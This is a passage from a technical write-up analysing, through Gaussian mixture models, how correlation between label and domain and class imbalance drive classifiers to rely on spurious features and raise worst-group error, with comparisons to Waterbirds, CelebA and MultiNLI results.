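*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) proves that, for two classes with means at +μ and −μ, the minimiser is unique and is a positive multiple of Σ⁻¹μ. The proof splits w into a part along Σ⁻¹μ and a remainder orthogonal to μ. The remainder adds noise to the score without moving the classes apart, so it is zero at the minimum. At α = 0 the two remaining clouds are separated by Δ_core + Δ_spur, so cross-entropy gives κ = 1, as squared loss does.

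Park and colleagues arrive at the same direction, Σ⁻¹(Δ_core + Δ_spur), for classifiers trained with cross-entropy. They argue that logistic regression recovers the ideal classifier "under correct model specification", meaning that the true log-odds are a linear function of the features. This holds in the case they describe, where some groups have a probability close to zero. But when minority groups are present, each class is a mixture of two Gaussians and the true log-odds are generally not linear.

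A different argument covers every α and gives a result to replace theirs. Let the residual r measure how wrong the model is on an example. For squared loss, r is 1 − y(wᵀx + b), and for cross-entropy, it is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label.

1. At the minimum of either loss, the average of y·r·(x − c) is zero. (By symmetry, the boundary passes through the centre for cross-entropy too.)
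2. Within a group with mean μ, the average of r(x − c) is the group's average residual times (μ − c), plus the average of r(x − μ).
3. Stein's lemma, a standard identity for normal distributions, says that this last average equals Σ times the average gradient of r. The residual depends on x only through the score, so its gradient is a multiple of w.
4. In the majority groups y(μ − c) is ½(Δ_core + Δ_spur), and in the minority groups it is ½(Δ_core − Δ_spur). Let q be the minority groups' share of the total residual. Collecting terms gives

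w ∝ Σ⁻¹(Δ_core + (1 − 2q)Δ_spur).

So κ = 1 − 2q for both losses, where q is the minority share of the residual. A classifier that had learned nothing would be equally wrong everywhere, so q would equal the minority share of the data, 2α, and κ would equal 1 − 4α = ρ. Once the classifier relies on the domain, it is more wrong on minority examples than on majority ones. Minority examples then count for more than their share of the data because they make up a larger share of the residual, and κ falls below ρ.

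In the running example, minority examples are 5% of the data. Under squared loss they account for 12.2% of the residual, which gives the κ of 0.76 found above. The equation for cross-entropy has to be solved numerically, because q depends on w. At the solution, the average probability on the wrong label is about 13% in the majority groups and 42% in the minority groups. That makes q about 14.6% and κ about 0.71.

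Taking κ = 1 from the limiting case would overstate the weight on the spurious difference by about 40% here. The discrepancy grows as minority groups become less rare. When the differences are orthogonal and the majority fraction is 80%, as in one of the benchmarks that Park and colleagues use, κ can't exceed 0.6 under either loss.

### The exact log-odds

The analyst chooses to restrict the classifier to a linear score. Without that restriction, a sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data would learn the true log-odds, which follow directly from the Gaussian densities.

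Write u = Δ_coreᵀΣ⁻¹(x − c) for the evidence from the core difference and v = Δ_spurᵀΣ⁻¹(x − c) for the evidence about the domain. Suppose that the two differences are orthogonal. All four group means are then equally far from the centre in noise units, and the density of group (y, s) at x is proportional to exp((yu + sv)/2). Each majority group has a share of (1 + ρ)/4 and each minority group (1 − ρ)/4. Adding the two groups in each class and dividing gives

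log-odds of +1 = u + log{ [(1 + ρ)eᵛ + (1 − ρ)] / [(1 + ρ) + (1 − ρ)eᵛ] }.

The core evidence enters in full, and linearly. The domain evidence enters through a curve. Around v = 0, where the background is ambiguous, the curve has slope ρ, so the log-odds there behave like u + ρv, which is the direction of the pooled mean difference. As v grows, the curve flattens and approaches

log((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) = log((1 − 2α)/(2α)).

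For very negative v it approaches the same value with a minus sign. No background, however unmistakable, can contribute more than this.

The cap is the logarithm of the imbalance ratio τ. Once we are certain that a photograph shows water, more water tells us nothing further, and all that the background contributes is the odds of the two labels among photographs with water. At α = 0.025 those odds are 19 to 1, and the cap is log 19 ≈ 2.94. At α = 0.1 it is log 4 ≈ 1.39. At α = 0 there is no cap: the curve becomes the straight line v, and κ = 1 is exactly right. (If the differences overlap, certainty about the domain also moves the midpoint between the two classes, and the upper limit becomes log((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) − ω/2.)

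*Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (2022) derives the same kind of mixture in a different setting. There, one model learns two tasks whose labels are correlated, so the features for one task act as a spurious cue for the other. When the labels always agree, the optimal classifier is linear and uses both sets of features in full. When they agree half the time, it ignores the other task's features. In between, the paper's expression is a ratio of two-term sums like the one above. (The printed probability has this ratio upside down, so that evidence for a label would make the label less likely, but the weights given for the two extreme cases are correct.)

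A linear classifier's score changes at a constant rate with each feature. For cases in the running example where the spurious feature favors +1, the table shows how far below zero the core feature must be to outweigh it.

| Spurious feature | Exact log-odds | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

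The three agree fairly well up to a value of 2. In domain R the spurious feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so only 2.3% of its examples lie above 3, where the linear classifiers go badly wrong. For clouds this close together, a straight line is a reasonable approximation.

The two losses produce different classifiers when the domains are far apart. As δ_s grows, the classifier becomes able to identify the domain without error. The true log-odds are then u + 2.94 in domain R and u − 2.94 in domain G (again with α = 0.025). A linear score can represent these log-odds, so logistic regression recovers them. With squared loss, the offset on the same scale instead approaches ρ/(2a), which is about 9.5, more than three times the correct value. Results derived for squared loss may therefore exaggerate how much a classifier trained with cross-entropy relies on a conspicuous background.

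Even the exact log-odds, which give the lowest average error any classifier can achieve on the pooled population, depend on the domain whenever ρ isn't zero. The root cause is therefore neither the choice of loss nor the linear restriction. A more flexible model would limit the background's influence to the cap but would not remove it.

Removing the domain term requires a change of objective. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) aims for the highest average accuracy with every group counted equally. It shows that the best prediction then comes from dividing each group's probability given x by that group's share of the data, and then summing over domains. In the Gaussian model with orthogonal differences, this cancels the domain term exactly and leaves u.

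For training, Liu and colleagues simplify the rule by assuming that the domain can be identified with certainty from each input. The correction then subtracts the logarithm of the group's share from each label's score. In the balanced case, the shift between the two labels equals the cap. On Waterbirds, the training counts give a shift of log(1,057/184) ≈ 1.7 towards landbirds on water and log(3,498/56) ≈ 4.1 towards waterbirds on land. The two shifts differ because waterbirds are also the rarer class.

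Subtracting the full cap of 2.94 assumes that the domain is certain. Near v = 0 the background is ambiguous and the domain contributes almost nothing to the log-odds, so this subtraction would push the prediction towards the label that is rare in whichever domain looks slightly more likely.

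## Error in the minority groups

The coefficient κ and the distances δ_c and δ_s determine the pooled classifier's error rate in each group. Unless another loss is named, κ below is the value that squared loss gives with unlimited training data when both labels and both domains are equally common.

### Exact error rates

With the boundary through the centre of the parallelogram, a majority group has the signed margin ½wᵀΔ_core + ½wᵀΔ_spur, and a minority group has ½wᵀΔ_core − ½wᵀΔ_spur. The noise in the score is √(wᵀΣw) for both. Put in w = Σ⁻¹(Δ_core + κΔ_spur) and suppose that the two differences are orthogonal in noise units, so that the cross terms vanish:

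- wᵀΔ_core = δ_c²
- wᵀΔ_spur = κδ_s²
- wᵀΣw = δ_c² + κ²δ_s²

Dividing margin by noise gives

**minority error = Φ( −(δ_c² − κδ_s²) / (2√(δ_c² + κ²δ_s²)) )**

**majority error = Φ( −(δ_c² + κδ_s²) / (2√(δ_c² + κ²δ_s²)) ).**

The two minority groups have the same error, and so do the two majority groups. Whenever κ is positive, the minority error is the worst-group error.

Welfert and colleagues derive the same pair of expressions. Wang and Wang (2024), in *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation*, give an equivalent formula in which a feature's separability is m = δ²/4. They study the linear rule with the lowest average error rather than the one that minimises squared loss, but the formula covers both because the choice of loss affects only κ. In the running example (δ_c = δ_s = 2, α = 0.025), κ rounds to 0.76 for both rules, with the lowest-error value found numerically.

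### Why stronger correlation raises minority error

The proof has two steps: κ rises with ρ, and minority error rises with κ.

1. For orthogonal differences κ = ρ/(1 + aδ_s²), with a = (1 − ρ²)/4. As ρ goes from 0 to 1 the numerator grows and the denominator shrinks, so κ rises.
2. Write f(κ) = (δ_c² − κδ_s²)/√(δ_c² + κ²δ_s²), so that minority error is Φ(−f/2). When we differentiate f, the terms in κ²δ_s⁴ cancel, which leaves

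f′(κ) = −δ_c²δ_s²(1 + κ) / (δ_c² + κ²δ_s²)^(3/2).

This is negative for every κ above −1. As κ rises f falls, and Φ(−f/2) rises.

The same calculation for the majority groups gives a derivative proportional to +(1 − κ), so majority error falls until κ reaches 1. Welfert and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove that, for every α below 1/4, ERM has strictly higher worst-group error than training on balanced groups. Balanced training gives κ = 0 and an error of Φ(−δ_c/2) in all four groups.

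Wang and Wang prove the corresponding result for the rule with the fewest mistakes, with one exception. In the notation used here, its reliance on the spurious feature rises steadily with the correlation as long as

√(1 + δ_s²/4) < √(1 + δ_c²/4) + 2.

For δ_c = 2, this means δ_s is below about 6.5. Above that value, and with ρ close to 1, there can be several optimal classifiers. The paper attributes this to a classifier being able to do equally well in training by relying on either feature. Squared loss doesn't have this problem, since it has a single minimum.

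### The running example

With δ_c = δ_s = 2, the minority error simplifies to Φ(−(1 − κ)/√(1 + κ²)). At ρ = 0.9, κ is 0.756, so the error is Φ(−0.244/1.254) = Φ(−0.194) = 42.3%. The average in the last column weights the minority groups by their combined share, (1 − ρ)/2.

| ρ | α | κ | Minority error | Majority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
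| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.29 | 24.6% | 10.8% | 14.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.76 | 42.3% | 8.1% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50.0% | 7.9% | 7.9% |

(At ρ = 1 the 50% is the error on any minority examples that turn up after training.)

Average error halves from the top row to the bottom, while minority error triples. A developer who measured only average error, on data like the training data, would conclude that the more strongly correlated datasets produced better classifiers.

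Minority error is most sensitive to α when α is small. Raising α from 0 to 0.025 cuts it by 7.7 percentage points, or about 3 points for each extra 1% of the data in each minority group. At α = 0.1 minority error is 27.6%, and it falls by 11.7 points between there and perfect balance, or less than 1 point for each extra 1%. Wang and Wang conclude that adding minority examples helps at first but does little once the groups are nearly balanced.

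### How the means enter

The next table holds ρ at 0.9 and δ_c at 2 and varies only how far apart the domains are.

| δ_s | κ | κδ_s² | Minority error | Majority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.9 | 23.5% | 13.2% | 13.7% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 3.0 | 42.3% | 8.1% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 8.2 | 76.8% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| 20 | 0.045 | 18.0 | 99.9% | under 0.1% | 5.0% |

κ falls down the table while minority error climbs, because the margin depends on the product κδ_s². The last row uses the distances from the 2020 simulations by Sagawa and colleagues. Its classifier is almost the same as the crude scenery rule.

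A classifier does worse than chance on the minority groups when their means lie on the wrong side of its boundary, which happens when

κδ_s² > δ_c².

At ρ = 0.9 and δ_c = 2, a δ_s of about 2.4 is enough. When the training data contain no minority examples, κ = 1 and the condition becomes δ_s > δ_c. The outcome then depends on the squared length of the core signal minus that of the spurious signal. Behnia and colleagues use this difference as the numerator of their signal ratio.

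With even a few minority examples, κδ_s² can't exceed ρ/a, however far apart the domains are. Minority error therefore stays below 50% for every δ_s if ρ/a is less than δ_c². For δ_c = 2, this condition holds for correlations up to about 0.62, which means minority groups that each make up at least 9.5% of the data.

A larger δ_c lowers minority error at any correlation. Wang and Wang illustrate the effects of δ_c and δ_s on synthetic data in which domain and label agreed 99.9% of the time, measuring accuracy on balanced test data. Accuracy was 52.8% with δ_c = 2.8 and δ_s = 4.5. It rose to 82.7% when δ_c was raised to 4.5, and to 97.0% when δ_s was then lowered to 2.8. The formulas above, with κ set for the fewest mistakes, give 57%, 83% and 94%, which is the right order but a close match only in the second case.

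### The same ξ, different errors

For orthogonal differences ξ, the cosine that Yao and colleagues use to summarise the correlation, depends only on ρδ_s/δ_c. Take δ_c = 2 and compare two datasets in which ρδ_s = 1.8, so that ξ = 0.74 in both:

| ρ | δ_s | κ | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.76 | 42.3% | 8.1% |
| 0.45 | 4 | 0.11 | 28.9% | 8.1% |

Each minority group makes up 2.5% of the first dataset and 13.75% of the second, and the extra examples lower κ. If ξ stays at 0.74 while ρ becomes very small and δ_s very large, minority error falls towards 15.9%. In the other direction, ρ = 1 with δ_s = 1.8 gives 44.4%. So even when δ_c is known, a ξ of 0.74 is compatible with any minority error between those two figures.

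### Overlapping differences

If the overlap ω = Δ_coreᵀΣ⁻¹Δ_spur isn't zero, the cross terms return, and

minority error = Φ( −(δ_c² − (1 − κ)ω − κδ_s²) / (2√(δ_c² + 2κω + κ²δ_s²)) ).

For the majority groups, the numerator in brackets becomes δ_c² + (1 + κ)ω + κδ_s². Park and colleagues write the worst-group error as a core term plus or minus a spurious term, and note that the minus sign, which applies when the majority groups do worse, is rare. In this model, the majority groups do worse exactly when wᵀΔ_spur is negative, which for ERM means ω < −ρδ_s². This requires the core and spurious differences to point in strongly opposed directions.

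Outside that case, stronger correlation still raises κ. The derivative of κ with respect to ρ has the sign of 1 + δ_s²(1 + ρ²)/4 + ρω/2, and this is positive whenever ω is above −ρδ_s². Minority error also still rises with κ above −1, since the only change to f′ is that δ_c²δ_s² − ω² replaces δ_c²δ_s² in the numerator and the new noise term replaces the old one underneath. (κ can drop below −1 only if δ_c is greater than 4.)

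When the two differences overlap, correlation no longer explains the whole gap in error between groups. With δ_c = δ_s = 2 and ω = 2, the differences are at 60 degrees. At ρ = 0.9, minority error is 45.6% and majority error is 4.3%. Balanced training lowers minority error to 24.4% and raises majority error to 10.6%. A gap remains because the minority means are closer together than the majority means. A linear classifier that ignores the domain has 19.3% error in every group, which is the lowest worst-group error any linear classifier can achieve.

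### Average error against worst-group error

When the core and spurious differences are orthogonal, the classifier with κ = 0 uses only the core features. As κ, the weight on the spurious difference, increases slightly from 0, minority error rises at a rate of φ(δ_c/2)δ_s²/(2δ_c) per unit of κ, where φ is the standard normal density, and majority error falls at the same rate. The majority groups hold (1 + ρ)/2 of the data and the minority groups (1 − ρ)/2, so average error falls at ρ times that rate. Giving the spurious features a small weight therefore reduces average error whenever the correlation is positive, however weak it is.

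The core-only classifier also has the lowest possible worst-group error. When all four groups are the same size, the exact log-odds depend only on the core evidence, so no classifier can have an average error below Φ(−δ_c/2). The worst group's error is at least as high as the average, so it can't be below Φ(−δ_c/2) either, and the core-only classifier attains this bound. Unless ρ or δ_s is zero, no single classifier minimises both worst-group error and average error on the pooled data.

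Some of the harm to minority groups comes from having a single boundary at all, and some from the way ERM weights the groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* isolates the cost of the single boundary. It compares the best single classifier with a pair of classifiers, one for the majority groups and one for the minority groups, and finds a gap of

Φ(−δ_c/2) − Φ(−½√(δ_c² + δ_s²)).

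In the running example, this gap is 15.9% − 7.9% = 8.0 points. ERM at ρ = 0.9 adds another 26.4 points by moving the boundary to suit the majority. With δ_s = 4, the gap is 14.6 points and ERM adds another 60.9. The pair of classifiers is an idealised benchmark because using it requires knowing whether an example's domain and label agree, and anyone who knew that and could see the domain would already know the label.

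Squared loss can also do badly by both measures. In the two-feature simulation by Welfert and colleagues (δ_c ≈ 5.6, δ_s ≈ 7.9, α = 1/64), the core features alone are nearly perfect. The formulas give:

| Linear rule | κ | Minority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core features only | 0 | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| Fewest mistakes | 0.105 | 1.5% | 0.09% |
| Squared loss | 0.32 | 18.6% | 0.58% |

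Giving the spurious feature some weight reduces the average error here, but training with squared loss gives it three times too much, and the resulting average error is more than twice that of the core-only rule. There is no trade-off between the minority groups and the average in such a case, since the classifier does worse on both, because squared loss is a poor proxy for the number of mistakes.

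Trained networks also show a trade-off, but its direction depends on how the average is taken. Yao and colleagues compared ERM with GroupDRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO cut worst-group error from 36.3% to 9.4% but raised average error from 3.0% to 8.2%. On CelebA, it cut worst-group error from 52.2% to 12.8% and raised average error from 5.1% to 7.9%.

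In the comparison by Park and colleagues, however, GroupDRO reduced both average error (from 15.9% to 11.2%) and worst-group error (from 30.9% to 21.4%) on Waterbirds. This is probably because half the test images come from minority groups, so a plain average gives those groups ten times the weight they have in training. Weighting the groups equally in the running example would likewise give ERM an average error of 25.2%, well above the core-only classifier's 15.9%.

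### When the classifier can identify the domain

A classifier that can identify the domain without error does best, on average, by following the exact log-odds. In domain R these are the core evidence u plus the cap found earlier,

L = log((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)),

and in domain G they are u − L. Within each group, u is normal with mean yδ_c²/2 and standard deviation δ_c. A minority example in domain R has y = −1, so the classifier gets it wrong when u exceeds −L. The chance of that is

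**minority error = Φ( −δ_c/2 + L/δ_c ),**

and the same steps for a majority example give Φ(−δ_c/2 − L/δ_c). Domain G has the same two rates by symmetry. (Overlap between the differences makes no difference here, because a classifier that knows the domain can measure the core evidence from that domain's own midpoint.)

For δ_c = 2:

| ρ | Minority error | Majority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
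| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 32.6% | 6.1% | 12.7% |
| 0.9 | 68.2% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 0.99 | 95.0% | under 0.1% | 0.5% |

Minority error exceeds 50% when L is greater than δ_c²/2. For δ_c = 2, this happens when there are more than about 7.4 majority examples for every minority example, which is equivalent to a correlation above 0.76.

Collecting more data the same way would only bring a trained classifier closer to these error rates, since no method can achieve a lower average error on this population. Better core features would help. At ρ = 0.9, minority error falls from 99% with δ_c = 1 to 68% with δ_c = 2 and 10% with δ_c = 4.

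### Is this a failure?

A classifier with the lowest possible average error isn't obviously flawed. Suppose again that the domain is easy to identify, and that ρ = 0.9 and δ_c = 2. In a set of 10,000 examples, 500 belong to minority groups.

| Rule | Mistakes on 500 minority examples | Mistakes on 9,500 majority examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 341 | 64 | 405 |
| Core features only | 79 | 1,507 | 1,587 |

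Ignoring the background would prevent 262 mistakes in the minority groups but cause 1,443 new ones in the majority groups. If all mistakes are equally serious and future data resemble these, using the background is better.

This argument holds even though scenery doesn't cause a bird to be a waterbird. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and light at night, which are correlated because both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tide wouldn't change the light, but the relationship is stable and could still help predict one from the other.

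*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* proves that, in linear regression with more parameters than examples, removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the groups are balanced, and can make a model more susceptible to other spurious features. By contrast, in the Gaussian model with unlimited data, removing an orthogonal spurious difference does not lower accuracy when the groups are balanced.

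The usual reply is that average error on the training population is the wrong target, partly because group shares may change after training. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, point out that errors on minority groups barely affect training accuracy but become substantial once those groups make up more of the test data.

According to the survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease. If a token reveals the hospital, it helps predict pneumonia only while each hospital's proportion of pneumonia cases stays roughly the same. Opening a specialist ward could change a hospital's proportion without changing how the disease looks on an X-ray.

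If minority examples make up a share m of the new population, the classifier with the known domain has an average error of 0.7% + 67.5% × m. This is lower than the core-only classifier's 15.9% as long as m is below about 0.225, which is four and a half times the minority share in training. At m = 0.5, its average error is 34.4%, more than double the core-only figure. In this example, using the background still reduces average error after a modest drift in group shares, but increases it when the groups are balanced.

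A developer who knows the new shares can do better than ignoring the background. Only the offset L depends on the shares, and replacing it with log((1 − m)/m) gives the best classifier for the new population. At m = 0.225, where the other two classifiers both have an average error of 15.9%, this classifier's average error is 12.0%.

The case for worst-group error is strongest when the future group shares are unknown. The average error over groups cannot exceed the highest group error, and it equals that value if the whole population comes from the worst group. Welfert and colleagues therefore describe worst-group accuracy as a worst-case measure over all possible group shares. The core-only classifier has an error of at most 15.9% whatever the shares, and no classifier can guarantee a lower error. However, it makes nearly four times as many mistakes if the shares stay as they were.

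A second reason to reject average error applies even if the shares never change. When the groups are made up of people, the 262 prevented mistakes and the 1,443 new ones affect different people. Someone in a minority group faces a 68% chance of an error under one classifier and 16% under the other, and a low error rate for everyone else does not compensate them. Whether that justifies a higher total depends on how much harm a mistake does and what the developer owes to each group, neither of which is part of the training objective.

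## When one class is also rarer

The error rates above assume that both classes are equally common, as does the Gaussian calculation in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*. In real datasets, one class is often rarer. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found a large class imbalance in three of the four benchmarks they examined. In CelebA, for example, only 15% of the images show someone with blond hair.

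Let p be the share of class +1, the rarer class throughout this section. Let r₁ be the share of class +1 that comes from domain R, and r₀ the share of class −1 that does. In the balanced case, where p = 1/2, r₁ = 1 − 2α and r₀ = 2α.

### The direction barely changes

The average of s is 2r₁ − 1 in class +1 and 2r₀ − 1 in class −1, so the class means are

- class +1: c + ½Δ_core + ½(2r₁ − 1)Δ_spur
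- class −1: c − ½Δ_core + ½(2r₀ − 1)Δ_spur

and their difference is

**Δ_pool = Δ_core + (r₁ − r₀)Δ_spur.**

The share p doesn't appear. It does enter a, the variance of the domain within a class, which is now an average over two classes of different sizes:

**a = p·r₁(1 − r₁) + (1 − p)·r₀(1 − r₀).**

The total covariance of x is Σ + aΔ_spurΔ_spurᵀ + p(1 − p)Δ_poolΔ_poolᵀ, and its covariance with the label is 2p(1 − p)Δ_pool. These have the same form as before, so the earlier derivation still works and gives

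κ = (r₁ − r₀ − aω) / (1 + aδ_s²).

Class imbalance can therefore change the direction only through a. If both classes have the same share of examples from their unusual domain, a doesn't depend on p either. Waterbirds is very close to this case, with 5% of each class on the wrong background.

In CelebA, men make up 5.7% of the blond class, but women make up 51.7% of the dark-haired class. With R standing for "female", a is 0.22, and it would be 0.15 if the classes were the same size. For orthogonal differences and δ_s = 2, balancing the classes would raise κ from 0.23 to 0.26, so the classifier would rely slightly more on gender.

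### Why the correlation coefficient misleads

In the balanced case r₁ − r₀ equals the correlation ρ. In general it doesn't. The covariance between the label and the domain, each coded as 0 or 1, is p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀). Writing q = p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀ for the overall share of domain R, and dividing by the two standard deviations,

correlation = (r₁ − r₀) √( p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) ).

For Waterbirds this gives 0.87, against an r₁ − r₀ of 0.90. For CelebA it gives 0.31 against 0.43. (Both correlations match the values of Cramér's V given earlier.)

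The gap can be much larger. Keep r₁ = 0.95 and r₀ = 0.05, and make class +1 rarer:

| p | r₁ − r₀ | Correlation | κ at δ_s = 2, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.76 |

ERM gives the spurious difference the same relative weight in all three datasets, even though the last one would look fairly safe to someone who screened them by correlation.

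### The threshold moves against the rare class

The intercept is where p matters most. The average label is now 2p − 1, so b = 2p − 1 − wᵀE[x], and the boundary is the set of points where

wᵀ(x − E[x]) = 1 − 2p.

(Coding the labels as 0 and 1 and cutting the score at one half gives the same boundary.)

To see where this lies, write v = Σ⁻¹(Δ_core + κΔ_spur) and T = vᵀΔ_pool. The Sherman–Morrison identity gives the length of w as well as its direction:

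w = v · 2p(1 − p) / (1 + p(1 − p)T).

Dividing the boundary equation by the factor in front of v turns it into

vᵀ(x − E[x]) = (1 − 2p)/(2p(1 − p)) + (1 − 2p)T/2.

Let m̄ be the point halfway between the two class means. The overall mean E[x] lies closer to the common class, and on this score it sits (1 − 2p)T/2 below m̄. Measuring from m̄ instead therefore cancels the last term:

**vᵀ(x − m̄) = t, with t = (1 − 2p) / (2p(1 − p)).**

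An example now has to score t above the midpoint before the classifier assigns it to the rare class. The shift t depends only on p, not on the correlation, δ_c or δ_s.

Some shift is justified because a rare label needs more evidence. If each class were a single Gaussian with covariance Σ + aΔ_spurΔ_spurᵀ, the shift with the fewest mistakes would be log((1 − p)/p). Squared loss gives nearly the same shift at p = 0.4 (0.42 against 0.41), but a larger one at p = 0.2 (1.88 against 1.39) and a much larger one at p = 0.01 (49 against 4.6). A shift of 49 is so far beyond both clouds in the running example that the classifier almost never predicts the rare class. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) describes the same outcome in practice, where a model under extreme imbalance may always predict the common class and its accuracy still looks high.

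If r₁ + r₀ isn't 1, the midpoint m̄ also shifts from the centre of the parallelogram by ½(r₁ + r₀ − 1)Δ_spur. This second shift comes from unequal domains and remains even when the classes are balanced.

### The running example with a 20% class

Take δ_c = δ_s = 2, orthogonal differences, r₁ = 0.95, r₀ = 0.05 and p = 0.2. Then r₁ − r₀ = 0.9 and a = 0.0475, so κ is 0.76, exactly as with equal classes. The midpoint is at the centre c, and t = 0.6/0.32 = 1.875.

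A group's mean score, measured from c, is (y/2)δ_c² + (s/2)κδ_s². This is 0.49 for the rare class in its unusual domain, which is below the threshold. The noise in the score is √(4 + 0.76² × 4) ≈ 2.51, so the error there is Φ((1.875 − 0.49)/2.51) = 71.0%. The same steps give the other groups, and setting r₁ = r₀ = 1/2 or p = 1/2 separates the two effects:

| Group | Neither | Correlation only | Imbalance only | Both |
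|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare class, usual domain | 15.9% | 8.1% | 47.5% | 25.7% |
| Rare class, unusual domain | 15.9% | 42.3% | 47.5% | 71.0% |
| Common class, unusual domain | 15.9% | 42.3% | 2.6% | 17.3% |
| Common class, usual domain | 15.9% | 8.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

A group's error depends on whether its label and domain agree when there is only correlation, and only on its class when there is only imbalance. When both are present, the errors compound in the rare class's minority group, which holds 1% of the data. The common class's minority group now has lower error than the rare class's majority group, a reversal that occurs once p falls below about 0.23.

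Average error is even more misleading here than before. Moving the threshold away from the centre lowers the average on this population from 9.8% to 7.5%, but raises worst-group error by 29 points. Squared loss accounts for part of that rise but not most of it, since a shift of log 4 would still leave 64.0% error in the worst group, with an average of 7.2%.

### The worst group in Waterbirds and CelebA

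Whenever κ is positive and the threshold lies on the rare class's side of the centre, the rare class's minority group is the worst of the four. Both the spurious weight and the threshold reduce its margin. The group counts show which group this is in each dataset:

| Group | Training images | Share of its class | Share of all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.0% | 3.8% |
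| Blond man | 1,387 | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| Dark-haired woman | 71,629 | 51.7% | 44.0% |

Trained networks mostly fit the prediction. In their 2020 study of model size, Sagawa and colleagues found that large models had their highest test errors on waterbirds on land and on blond men. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports that the smallest training group generally performs worst at test time under ERM.

This agreement is weaker evidence for the threshold than it looks, because these groups also have the fewest training images. In a strongly regularised GroupDRO model on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues measured a gap between training and test accuracy of 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. With unlimited data, this gap would disappear. The threshold and the shortage of images both predict poor accuracy on the same groups, so we can't use group counts to distinguish the two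 explanations.

### Balancing classes need not balance groups

With unlimited data, making the classes equally common in training removes the threshold shift t but not the tilt in the direction. A developer can do this without domain labels by discarding examples from the common class, drawing the rare class more often, or giving it more weight in the loss. All three methods set p to 1/2 but leave r₁ and r₀ unchanged, so the tilt, which depends on r₁ − r₀, remains.

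In Waterbirds, randomly discarding landbirds until the classes match leaves about 1,057 landbirds on land and 56 on water, along with 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. This is almost exactly the balanced case with α = 0.025, and the minority groups together still make up 5.0% of the images. The same procedure helps more in CelebA, where it raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%, because the common class had no rare group.

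Putting these shares into the Gaussian model, with δ_c = δ_s = 2 and orthogonal differences purely for illustration, gives the following error in the rarer class's minority group:

| Group shares from | As collected | Classes balanced | Core features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66% | 42% | 15.9% |
| CelebA | 76% | 28% | 15.9% |

MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, has balanced classes but severely imbalanced groups. The task is to say whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it (entailment) or does neither, and each answer accounts for a third of the training pairs. But 76% of pairs with a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence are contradictions, and only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs combine such a word with entailment. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, ERM reached 82.5% accuracy on average but 65.7% in the worst group.

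Idrissi and colleagues compared the two kinds of balancing directly. They tuned every method for worst-group accuracy on validation data, which is why their ERM baselines are high:

| Training data | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| As collected | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| Classes balanced by resampling | 86.1% | 82.9% |
| Classes balanced by discarding | 82.4% | 79.9% |
| Groups balanced by resampling | 87.6% | 84.3% |
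| Groups balanced by discarding | 89.1% | 85.6% |

Balancing groups gave higher worst-group accuracy on both datasets, but several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.7 to 3.7 points).

The Gaussian model doesn't predict the drop on Waterbirds when landbirds are discarded. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) also reports this drop, in networks trained to completion, and attributes it to the loss of images showing landbirds on water, which fall from 184 to about 56. In the model this loss does no harm because the group keeps its share of the class, so the harm must come from having fewer images.

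With resampling and reweighting, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training on CelebA and on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. LaBonte and colleagues think the network overfits the few examples in the rare class's minority group because it trains on them repeatedly. As a compromise, they discard only some of the common class and resample the rest. On Waterbirds, a 2:1 mixture reached 81.1% worst-group accuracy, against 79.9% for resampling alone, but on CelebA discarding alone was still the best of the methods they tried.

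Balancing groups by repeating or upweighting training examples can lead to similar collapses, as Zhang (2025) reports for CelebA and CivilComments in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*. Where class balancing does work, it may be because it happens to improve the group balance, which is how Hill and colleagues explain the success of class-balanced last-layer retraining.

### Adding negatives in Camelyon17

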